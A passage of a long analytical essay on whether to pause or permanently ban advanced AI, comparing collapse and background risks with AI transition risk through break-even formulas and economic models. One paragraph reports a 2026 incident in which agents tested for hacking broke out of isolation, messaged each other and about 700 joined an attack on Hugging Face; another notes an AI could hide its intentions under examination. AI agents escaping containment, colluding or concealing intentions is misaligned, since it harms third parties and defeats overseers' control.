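| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |

The chance that civilisation eventually collapses for good depends both on r, its chance of recovering from each collapse, and on its chance of reaching safety in each age. If r is 90%, the chance of eventual permanent collapse is about 9% when civilisation has an even chance of reaching safety in each age, and 100% when it has no chance of reaching safety.

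There is very little evidence on whether a collapse would be permanent. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* reports on research in which the survival of technological civilisations depended on how they governed themselves, used resources and recovered from collapse, and some types seemed doomed. In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Seth Baum and colleagues (2019) consider four broad paths: staying much as we are, suffering a catastrophe, transforming ourselves through technology, and spreading beyond Earth. They think the first is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Even a safe civilisation would therefore have to leave Earth eventually, though it would have hundreds of millions of years to do so.

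Advanced AI could end the cycle if it succeeded and removed most of the other dangers. Self-sustaining settlements on other worlds might also end it, because some of humanity could then survive a war or pandemic on Earth. Better vaccines and air filters, or the kind of global governance that Bostrom considers, could also lower the yearly risk without superintelligence. None of these has to work in our century. Even a 1% chance of success in each industrial age would give humanity a 9% chance of eventual safety if r is 90%, and a 50% chance if r is 99%.

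Even if advanced AI is the only way out, a recovered civilisation could still build it, and would face the transition risk then. Suppose each industrial age has a 40% chance of AI success, a 10% chance of AI failure and a 50% chance of collapsing before either, with r at 90%. In the long run, AI succeeds in 73% of cases and fails in 18%, and 9% end in permanent collapse. e would be zero only if every industrial age gave up AI. A ban would have to outlast the governments that enforced it, and a later civilisation might learn how to make computer chips from old books without learning why people had given up AI.

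## Whether advanced AI would be given up for good, and other routes to greater intelligence

In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that either people work out how to make advanced AI go well or "we wait for the asteroid to hit". AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* treats the asteroid as a stand-in for every danger other than AI, because Ord put the existential risk from asteroids at only about one in a million over the next century. Altman left out the possibilities that people could build AI later or become more capable by some other means. If either is likely, the danger of collapse counts against a halt only for as long as the halt lasts.

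### How a pause could become indefinite

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose restrictions on advanced AI that have no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years. Some past moratoria were temporary, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research that biologists began in 1974 and soon ended, and the 2014 moratorium on experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. But the 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning and on editing heritable genes show no sign of ending.

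Barnett argues that an AI pause could become indefinite in three ways. Legislators could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could also keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, became part of a plan to close every plant. Or regulators could keep adding requirements until nobody found AI worth building. Building nuclear plants stayed legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly changed since 1990.

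He expects governments to extend a pause by default. If the law requires companies to prove that an AI is safe, they might fail for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Ending the pause would also become more frightening each year, because chips would keep improving and companies might make a sudden leap once they were free to use them. A government that foresaw this might prefer to wait.

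This is a good argument that a pause could last longer than its supporters intended, but Barnett's 10% to 50% is not the chance that AI is never built, because he considers a permanent halt separately. Over centuries, people under a world government strong enough to enforce the ban might come to see technological standstill as natural, until some other disaster killed them. He doesn't find such scenarios particularly plausible.

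### How long a ban could hold

Barnett doubts that a ban could last, mainly because AI gets cheaper to build. He estimates that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. In computer vision, better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months, although that estimate is very uncertain. At these rates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in about six years.

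Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being a tax haven than it could from breaking the ban. Barnett therefore concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose similarly argues that a global pause is unlikely and that the institutions needed to enforce one would make permanent tyranny more likely.

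The ban would slow the improvements in chips and algorithms that threaten it. One reader of Barnett's essay pointed out that chips have improved so fast because selling them is very profitable, and that a ban that made them ten times as expensive would remove much of the profit. AI Impacts expects algorithms to improve much more slowly too, as money and talent move to other industries. If both trends slowed to a tenth of their past rates, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take almost sixty years.

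There are precedents for halts of about that length. No nuclear plant whose construction began in the United States after 1978 came into operation until 2023. Regulation caused this halt, and the rest of the economy kept growing, though someone told in 1978 what would happen might have expected a war or a police state. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. There was also a serious failure when the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them.

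AI Impacts concludes that governments could stop AI for 50 years or so without ruining society, but finds much less evidence about whether they could do so for a thousand years. An institution lasting that long would have to persuade each new generation to keep it, and a hated police state might find this harder than an ordinary regulator. If each generation had a 90% chance of keeping the ban, the ban would have about a 70% chance of lasting a century and a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years.

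A ban would prevent AI from ever arriving only if something permanently destroyed civilisation before the ban ended. If the yearly chance of permanent destruction is b and the yearly chance that the ban ends is u, the probability that destruction comes first is about b / (b + u).

| Average length of the ban | b = 0.02% a year | b = 0.1% a year | b = 0.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 5% | 26% |
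| 100 years | 2% | 9% | 41% |
| 1,000 years | 17% | 50% | 88% |

The first column uses the tournament experts' estimates for extinction from engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The last column treats every outcome in Alexander's 50% a century as permanent, which is far too pessimistic. If a ban lasted about as long as history suggests, AI would very probably still arrive unless the background risk was close to Alexander's figure. The calculation assumes that the two chances are constant and independent, but a poorer and more authoritarian world could be both more fragile and slower to lift the ban.

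### Whether anyone wants a permanent ban

David Manheim, who wrote the debate's opening overview, replied that Barnett was arguing against something few people had proposed. Manheim wants lasting restrictions on dangerous systems, but he also wants research to continue and governments to allow any kind of AI that experts find safe. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while letting laboratories study nuclear power. Barnett answered that "moratorium" normally means nobody builds the technology until the ban is lifted, and that prominent people had asked for exactly that.

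Manheim later accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he doubted that governments would keep a policy after everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. The restrictions could still last if people never agreed on that. He wants to restrict any system that isn't "pretty rigorously provably safe", and if nobody can meet this standard, his rules would have the same effect as a ban.

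The strictest well-known proposal, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is a worldwide treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes, though, that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, also wants a long pause because people have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable or safe.

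*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Aaron Scher on a possible treaty, draws on nuclear arms control, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept access to nuclear power, and an AI treaty could similarly offer the countries that join it safer kinds of AI. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Barnett thinks that amount might one day be enough for human-level AI, so the limit could eventually fail unless the treaty also slowed progress in algorithms.

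Haggstrom, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, comes closer to giving up AI for good. He wants a moratorium that either lasts indefinitely or ends only when there are guarantees of safety. Even with those guarantees, he would want people to think carefully about other problems, such as the concentration of power and whether life would keep its meaning if AI did everything, before "possibly" going ahead. If enough conditions of this kind were added, a conditional ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, and Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong.

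Other proposals would only slow development. *Deconfusing pauses* separates these from a long-term moratorium because regulation and economic measures could slow AI without worldwide agreement. An Anthropic employee gives the basic argument for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which is that people need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) calls for a slower pace, as does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Amodei would like an extra year or two, and proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on how fast to go, and international cooperation.

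Even with a yearly background risk of 0.7%, two extra years would add only 1.4 percentage points to the risk from other causes. The collapse argument is therefore almost irrelevant to Amodei's proposal. It has some force against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose delay could last for generations, and is strongest against a ban that nobody ever manages to lift.

### Selecting and editing embryos

If AI stayed banned for centuries, people might still become more intelligent through genetics. Embryo selection is the method closest to use. A couple having fertility treatment produces several embryos, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and the couple chooses the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Many thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, so the prediction is the sum of their estimated effects.

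In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that genetic differences among one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking it with perfect prediction would add 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Picking the best of a hundred, ten times as many, would add 18.8 points, which is less than twice the gain.

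Real predictions are much weaker. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos with the data then available. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect, had told prospective customers it could add more than six. The predictions work best for people of European ancestry, who make up most of the data. No child selected this way is yet old enough to confirm the gain. By 2025, parents in the United States could legally buy such predictions, while British clinics could test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

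A small average gain could still have a large effect on the number of exceptional people. If everyone's IQ were 10 points higher, the share of people above 145 would rise about sevenfold, from about 0.13% to 1%. That might offset more than a century of population decline if research depended mainly on such people. But most parents conceive without fertility treatment, and a child born in 2030 wouldn't be doing research until the 2050s.

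Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much more powerful method. Scientists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, select the best embryos and take new stem cells from those. They would repeat this for several generations before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add as many as 65 IQ points, and ten rounds as many as 130. The largest gains would take people far beyond anyone who has ever lived, so nobody knows whether the genetic effects would keep adding up.

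Nobody can do this with human cells yet. In 2025, researchers in Oregon made human eggs containing the DNA of skin cells, but only about 9% of those they fertilised grew into six-day embryos, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The researchers expected trials in patients to be at least a decade away. Their method uses up one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it wouldn't provide the large supply of eggs that repeated selection requires.

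Editing could change an embryo's genes directly instead of choosing among the combinations its parents produce. If each edit added a fifth of a point, a hundred accurate edits would add 20 points. Geneticists would first have to work out which variants cause differences in intelligence, since many of the variants used in current predictions are only located near the ones responsible. Editing can also damage chromosomes. The only known children with edited genomes were born in China after He Jiankui altered a single gene linked to HIV infection, and a court sent him to prison in 2019.

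Alexander objects that governments could ban genetic enhancement even more easily than AI. Laws on embryo editing support his point. Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the US Congress has for years barred regulators from considering applications to try it. In 2025, three organisations in the field called for a ten-year international moratorium. Clinics are also easier to inspect than software, which can be copied from one computer to another.

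His objection is weaker for embryo selection, because it is already sold in a large country and parents elsewhere can travel there. A world that banned AI might also still allow human enhancement. If it banned AI for Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons, it would have a strong motive to permit enhancement, and their plan needs only a small team of exceptional researchers. But a public suspicious enough of technology to stop AI might be just as hostile to designing children, although over several centuries only one sizeable country would need to try it.

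### Brain implants, institutions and narrow AI

Brain-computer interfaces read electrical signals from the brain, and some send signals back. They have helped paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. By September 2025, Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people, all in medical trials. Its founder, Elon Musk, hopes healthy people will eventually use implants to merge with AI.

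No study has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. A faster connection would help only if getting information in and out of the brain were the main limit on thought. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, while their senses take in around a billion. If so, the limit is inside the brain, where present implants do little. A person connected to a frozen AI would also gain no more than that AI could offer. Counting on this route within a few decades would be unwise, though nothing rules it out over centuries.

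Better institutions could make groups wiser without changing anyone's brain. In a forecasting tournament run for the American intelligence agencies, about an hour of training made volunteers' predictions roughly 10% more accurate. Gains of this size are far from superintelligence, but many of the dangers in Alexander's forecast can be addressed without it. Ordinary diplomats negotiated the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering. No law forbids better institutions, and some reforms could take effect within years. The difficulty is political, because the people who would have to adopt the reforms often benefit from the existing institutions.

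Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, is the most advanced of these routes. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and its makers have published more than 200 million predictions. Finding the shape of a single protein once took months or years. Programs like this could speed up vaccine research, and a ban on general AI could leave them legal. But narrow AI also carries risks. In 2025, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. These infect only bacteria and might treat disease, but similar methods could help someone design a virus that infects people.

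These alternatives could weaken the collapse argument without matching a superintelligence. They would only have to keep civilisation going until it is ready to build advanced AI, or lower the background risk enough that civilisation can manage without it.

### What a freeze in 2026 would leave in place

A ban that began now would still leave the world with capable AI. Most proposals target future systems more dangerous than today's and would leave existing ones in use. Developers have also released many models for anyone to download, and no government could recall every copy. Today's systems can write software, search scientific literature and help with research. They would become more useful even without further training, as people gave them better tools and found more uses for them.

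This would offset some of the decline that worries Alexander. Suppose frozen AI doubled the output of every researcher. With the population shrinking by 1.35% a year, as it would if women had 1.4 children each, the doubling would make up for about 51 years of decline. This gain would happen only once, so research output would then start falling again. AI that did routine work in offices and hospitals could also help a shrinking workforce support more retired people. But Bostrom doubts that systems just short of advanced AI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most patients.

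The same systems could add to the background risk. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and damage to political life, and warns that a pause would prolong the world's exposure to AI that already exists. In a failure of control in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

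Computer security might improve during a freeze. Attackers and defenders would have the same fixed set of models, and defenders could use them to search their own software and repair most of the weaknesses the models could find. Biological defences would spread more slowly, and if AI already gives a small group useful help with a pathogen, that help would remain available throughout the freeze.

Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger. A background risk of 0.1% a year amounts to about a 10% chance of catastrophe over a century. That chance would rise to about 18% if AI frozen at today's level doubled the yearly risk, and fall to about 5% if AI-assisted defences halved it. The forecasts of pandemics and nuclear war don't show which is more likely, because they don't assume that AI stops advancing.

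## What a future without advanced AI is worth, and how much AI risk it would justify

A world that gave up advanced AI might avoid collapse but stop advancing. Billions of people could still live in each century, many of them happy. Such a future might be worth almost nothing compared with one in which advanced AI goes well, or it might be worth nearly as much, depending on what makes a future valuable.

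### The value of a plateau

Suppose value is impersonal and proportional to the resources that people use well. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. A civilisation that stayed on Earth would therefore have about 4.5 × 10⁻³² of the energy available to one that spread as far as possible. On a scale where extinction is 0 and AI success is 1, the plateau would be worth less than 10⁻²⁸, even if AI success led to only a thousandth of that expansion.

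If eight billion people lived on Earth at any time and each lived to 80, a billion years would still contain about 10¹⁷ lives, more than ten million times the number of people alive today. On the resource view, losing all of them would be negligible compared with losing the stars. Some longtermists conclude that never developing advanced AI would be a loss on the same scale as extinction.

That conclusion holds only if the plateau is permanent. Settling other star systems might require advanced AI, because machines light years from Earth would have to build and repair everything without human help. But people would have hundreds of millions of years to find another way, or to change their minds about AI. If a civilisation that gave up AI had a 1% chance of eventually settling the stars and using them equally well, that chance alone would be worth 0.01. So on the resource view, the value of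 the comparison option, N, is almost exactly the probability that the plateau ends in expansion.

A bounded view, which puts a ceiling on how good a world can be, can make the plateau much more valuable. Suppose a future with total welfare W has value 1 − e^(−W/K), where K sets how soon the curve flattens. If K equals the welfare of a plateau that lasts a million years, then a plateau of 1,000 years is worth 0.001, one of a million years is worth 0.63, and one of ten million years is worth more than 0.9999. AI success, with vastly more welfare, is worth almost exactly 1. If K were instead the welfare of a million galaxies full of people, every plateau would again be worth almost nothing.

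The "common-sense utopia" that Forethought uses to show the appeal of a ceiling is much better than a plateau at today's level. In the utopia, science keeps advancing and animals suffer very little, while the plateau would keep today's wars, poverty and factory farms. Someone who thinks value has a low ceiling might rate the utopia at 0.9 and the plateau at 0.3, or rate the plateau below zero if they thought animal suffering outweighed human happiness.

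On a person-affecting view, the length of the plateau hardly matters, because everyone alive today would miss nearly all of it. If people now have 40 years left on average and AI success would give them 80 equally good years, N is 0.5. If it would give them 1,000 years, N is 0.04. Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans lead him to accept risks of up to 97%. A collapse in 2500 would change none of these figures, and even a background risk of 0.1% a year would take away only about 2% of the 40 years.

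Some philosophers hold that human extinction is bad only because of how people die out. Jan Narveson, for example, saw nothing wrong with everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if humanity ended as a result. Henry Sidgwick thought that for a utilitarian this would be the greatest crime imaginable. An AI might kill everyone within a week, or it might persuade everyone to stop having children, so that the last person dies comfortably a century later. A totalist would regard both outcomes as the loss of nearly everything of value. Someone who agrees with Narveson would regard the first as the worst mass killing possible but might see no loss in the second.

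On Narveson's view, failed AI has no single value, and a plateau that ended in voluntary depopulation would not be a tragedy. But the view doesn't settle how much AI risk to accept, because it leaves open how much a longer and richer life would be worth to the people who got one.

### The break-even risk

The break-even risk, p*, is the transition risk at which building advanced AI has the same expected value as the comparison option. Let G be the value of AI success, with V still standing for failed AI and N for the alternative, which here is never building advanced AI. Building is worth (1 − p)G + pV. Setting this equal to N and solving for p gives

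p* = (G − N) / (G − V)

The numerator is how much more success is worth than a future without AI, and the denominator is how much more success is worth than failure. With G at 1, the formula becomes (1 − N) / (1 − V).

Alexander's estimates show how much depends on N. Suppose the chance of destruction or decline without AI is exactly 50%, everything lost is lost for good, and a surviving civilisation would do as well without AI as with it. Then N is 0.5. If failed AI is worth 0, p* is 50%, so his 20% risk from AI is well worth taking.

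Now suppose that 80% of those collapses end in full recovery. N rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and p* falls to 10%, so a 20% risk is twice what the planner should accept. The break-even risk equals Alexander's 20% if 60% of collapses end in recovery. Researchers who have studied recovery mostly expect a higher chance than 60%, but part of Alexander's 50% is extinction, which rules out recovery.

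The result changes again if civilisation can reach only a plateau without AI. On the resource view, a plateau is worth almost nothing, so N is close to zero and p* is close to 100%, even if civilisation never collapses.

The table shows the break-even risk for several values of N and V.

| Value of never building AI (N) | V = −0.5 | V = 0 | V = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% | Any risk |
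| 0.1 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 10% | 11% |

"Any risk" means that even failed AI would be better than never building AI.

When V is near zero, raising N by 0.1 always lowers p* by about ten percentage points. Raising V from 0 to 0.1 adds about six points to p* if N is 0.5, but only one if N is 0.9. A small error in V therefore hardly matters to someone who expects a good future without AI, though a large negative V still does. If N is 0.9 and V is −4, the break-even risk is 2%.

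The formula takes N as given. When V is 0, p* is 1 − N, so valuing a future without AI at 0.9 means being willing to accept a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of AI success. People can therefore check a claimed value against a choice. Someone who says that a future without AI is worth only 0.05 should be willing to accept a 94% chance that everyone dies for a 6% chance of success. If they would refuse, they either value that future more highly than they say or reject expected value as a guide to such gambles.

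These figures assume that the only choice is between building AI now and never building it. The option of building it later would usually raise N, and so lower the break-even risk.

### How lasting danger shortens the future

A plateau can't last for a billion years if every century brings a serious chance of destruction. Let r be the chance per century that civilisation is permanently destroyed, and let v be the value of each century it survives. Civilisation gets the first century's value with probability 1 − r, the second's with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

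v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

The table applies this formula to estimates from earlier sections, assuming each risk stays the same forever. The tournament figures cover only extinction from engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

| Estimate | Risk per century | Expected future, in centuries' worth of value |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander, if every loss is permanent | 50% | 1 |
| Ord, for causes other than AI | 7% | 13 |
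| Tournament experts | 2% | 49 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.1% | 999 |

If the risk is 50% a century, all future centuries together are worth only as much as one century that is certain to happen. Using the superforecasters' figure for the risk, the future is worth almost a thousand times as much.

This large difference may have little effect on the break-even risk. Suppose that AI success would halve the risk in every century without changing the value of each century. If the risk starts at 2% per century, the expected future grows from 49 centuries' worth of value to 99, so N is 49/99 and the planner would accept a transition risk of about 51%. If it starts at 0.1%, the expected future grows from 999 to 1,999, and the planner would accept about 50%.

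A planner who gives every century equal weight should thus be willing to accept a 50% chance of losing everything to make a very safe world twice as safe. This reasoning depends on AI lowering the risk permanently, over tens of thousands of years. If AI lowered it for only one century, the benefit would be far smaller.

### Whether the danger would pass

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed this kind of model, and the philosopher David Thorstad later used it to question whether preventing existential catastrophes is as important as many longtermists believe. According to a summary by Riley Harris, Thorstad's main result is that removing all of this century's risk can be worth no more than the century itself.

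The algebra is short. If civilisation were certain to survive this century and then faced the usual risk r in every later one, its future would be worth

v + v(1 − r) / r = v / r

This is exactly v more than before, whatever r is. Halving this century's risk adds half of v, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When r is high, there is more risk to remove, but civilisation would probably not last long afterwards.

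The "time of perils" view avoids this result by assuming the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, which is Ord's estimate for all causes including AI, and 0.1% in every later century. A civilisation that survives this century can expect 1,000 centuries' worth of value, counting this one. Removing this century's risk adds a sixth of that, or about 167v, instead of v.

Ord has suggested that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the danger will fall if wisdom catches up. Thorstad replies that nobody has stated this argument precisely. He considers two ways to make it precise and finds neither convincing. He thinks the best case that the danger is temporary comes from Aschenbrenner's model, in which richer societies spend more on safety. But the model ties risk to how much people consume, while the worst risks plausibly come from new technology.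 More spending might also fail to contain them, and real societies might spend less than they should. Settling other planets would protect people from some disasters, but Thorstad doubts that it would help much against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

One reader of Harris's summary objected that Thorstad mentions advanced AI only in a footnote, although it is the main reason most people who believe in a time of perils expect the danger to end. Another reader defended the omission, arguing that a paper can't settle every question at once and that nobody has shown that aligned AI would remove all other dangers forever. Thorstad's arguments weaken the case that the danger will pass by itself, but they largely don't address whether AI would end it.

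Whether to build AI depends greatly on whether the danger would also pass without it. Bernard mentions space settlement and other advanced technologies as possible ways this could happen. Suppose that successful AI would immediately lower the risk to 0.1% a century, while a world without AI would face 7% a century for five centuries and 0.1% after that. The future without AI is then worth 699v, compared with 999v after AI success, so N is 0.7 and the break-even risk is 30%. If the risk stayed at 7% forever without AI, N would be about 0.01 and the break-even risk 99%. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely would accept a risk of up to 64%.

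These examples assume that successful AI brings no benefit except safety. If it also made each century better, N would be lower and the break-even risk higher. Even aligned AI may not keep the risk as low as 0.1% a century forever.

### Economists' models of the gamble

Economists have tried to work out the value of a future without AI from how much people gain by becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner measure utility by

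u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive. The number θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Death counts as 0.

In the model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever without AI, and could grow by 30% a year if AI succeeds. The planner discounts future utility by 3% a year, and misaligned AI kills everyone at once. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W_A, where W₀ is welfare without AI and W_A is welfare if AI succeeds. This is the earlier formula with V = 0 and N = W₀/W_A.

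In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a journal article first released as a working paper in 2023, the economist Charles Jones asks how many years a planner should use a dangerous AI. In his main example, each year of use makes people 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and danger happen at once and that consumption stays constant afterwards.

The planner stops using AI when the risk from another year outweighs the growth. This happens when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because 10% growth is 10 times the 1% risk. For an average American, Jones puts the ratio at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. At θ = 1, the ratio reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years of AI use and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. At θ = 2, the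 planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer.

| Model | θ | Extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | 0.7 | Any risk below 100% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 2 | 0.001% |
| Jones | 1 | 33% |
| Jones | 2 | 4% |
| Jones | 3 | 2% |

Growiec and Prettner report the highest risk the planner would accept for a fixed benefit, while Jones reports the risk the planner would choose after weighing each extra year. If the yearly risk in Jones's model is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts, even at θ = 1, because growth is then only five times the risk and a year of life is already worth six years of consumption.

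#### The ceiling on each person's welfare

The accepted risk falls so steeply because utility has an upper limit when θ is above 1. If people are already near that limit, even unlimited wealth can add very little utility, while extinction takes away all they have. Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1, but they acknowledge that people's attitudes to their own money may be a poor guide to the risks humanity should take.

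The two models also differ greatly in how close people today are to the maximum utility. In Jones's model with θ = 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum, so infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 14%. In Growiec and Prettner's model with the same θ, people today have about 99.998% of the maximum.

That figure comes from a questionable starting point. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level needed for survival. If a person can survive on a dollar a day, that is $17 million per person a year. If consumption were instead 25 times the survival level, or about $9,000 a year, the acceptable risk would be about 13% rather than 0.28% at θ = 1.5, and about 2% rather than 0.001% at θ = 2. They try many growth and discount rates but don't vary this starting point, so their results are less robust than the number of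 scenarios suggests.

Their assumption that failed AI is worth zero matters much less. If failed AI were worth 0.25, as Christiano guesses, the acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 would rise only from 0.28% to 0.37%.

#### Longer lives and lower background risk

Successful AI could give people longer lives as well as more wealth. According to slides by Jones (2025), a planner with θ = 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved death rates, compared with 2% or less if it only made people richer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

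A simplified calculation shows how the accepted risk can be so high. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year. Their remaining lives are worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years. If AI halved the death rate, their remaining lives would be worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. N is then 50/67, or about 0.75, so they would accept a 25% risk even if AI brought no extra wealth.

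Jones treats death from cancer and death from AI as equivalent, because each person dies either way. But Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept risks to their own lives partly because children and others will live on, and nobody lives on after extinction. On an impersonal view, then, a 1% chance of extinction is much worse than a 1% chance of death for each person separately.

Extinction risk from other causes could change the cautious results just as sharply. Growiec and Prettner's main calculations assume that civilisation without AI keeps growing forever. They add that a constant background risk of extinction would work like a higher discount rate, and would leave their results broadly the same if AI didn't affect it. But if that risk were 50% a century, or about 0.7% a year, and successful AI removed it, the acceptable risk from AI would rise from 0.28% to about 19%, with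 θ at 1.5 and their other assumptions unchanged. Removing a background risk of 0.1% a year would raise it to about 3.5%.

Growiec and Prettner note that AI could raise this risk as well as lower it, and they think misaligned AI is far more dangerous than any background risk AI could remove. Their estimate of the danger from AI may be right, but it doesn't affect the break-even risk, which is the figure they would compare that estimate with.

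#### Future people

The discount rate makes distant centuries almost irrelevant. At 3% a year, utility a century from now counts for about 5% as much as utility today. With θ at 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over. A planner who weighted every century equally could never accept this if humanity would otherwise last forever.

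Growiec and Prettner also assume that the decision about AI doesn't affect population growth, so their model leaves out the possibility that AI success would allow many more people to live. The ceiling applies to each person's utility, so a larger population could have far more total welfare than any amount of wealth could give the present one. If AI success quickly led to ten times as many equally happy people, and the planner counted all of them, N would fall from 0.997 to about 0.1. The acceptable risk would then rise from 0.28% to about 90%, even with θ at 1.5.

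This is why economists who assume a ceiling on how much wealth can improve a life can reach such different conclusions from longtermists who compare a future on Earth with one spread across the stars. The economists treat AI success mainly as a way to make people richer when they already have most of what wealth can give them, while the longtermists treat it as a way to create vastly more good lives.

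#### Paying to reduce the risk

A planner who would accept a large risk may still give up a lot to reduce it. When θ is 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a 45% risk but would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This willingness is less strange than it sounds, because at 30% growth a year consumption would return to its original level in about seven years.

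In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. His results depend on assumptions about how much risk the money would remove.

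## How long it makes sense to wait

Building advanced AI now is better than never building it if its risk is below the break-even risk. Even then, building it now may be a mistake if people can also build it later, because it could be much safer in ten years. But background risk accumulates during those ten years, so a planner also has to work out how long to wait.

### Binder's model

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares what a planner gains and loses by putting off the launch of advanced AI. Let L be the background risk per year, r the transition risk, and k the rate at which safety research lowers r. A future in which humanity survives both dangers is worth 1 and any other future is worth 0, so the planner only has to maximise the chance of survival. If the transition risk is r₀ today, a launch after t years succeeds with probability

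P(t) = e^(−Lt) × (1 − r₀e^(−kt))

Here e^(−Lt) is the chance that nothing else destroys civilisation during the wait, and the bracketed term is the chance that the launch then goes well.

Another year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about kr. It also costs about L(1 − r), because a disaster during that year would prevent a launch that had a 1 − r chance of success. The planner should wait until the gain is no larger than the cost, which happens when kr = L(1 − r), or

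r = L / (L + k)

In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1% a year (L = 0.001) and the transition risk falls by about 10% a year (k = 0.1). The planner should launch when the transition risk reaches about 1%. If that risk is 20% today, the planner should wait about 30 years, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%. The exact date matters little, since waiting 15 or 60 years gives about 94%.

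Alexander's 50% a century corresponds to L = 0.0069. With k still at 0.1, the planner should wait 11 years, until the transition risk falls to 6.5%, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 86%. Even waiting 30 years would give about the same 80% chance as launching today. So someone who fully accepts Alexander's estimate and assumes that nothing lost is ever recovered still has a good reason to wait if AI is becoming safer at this rate.

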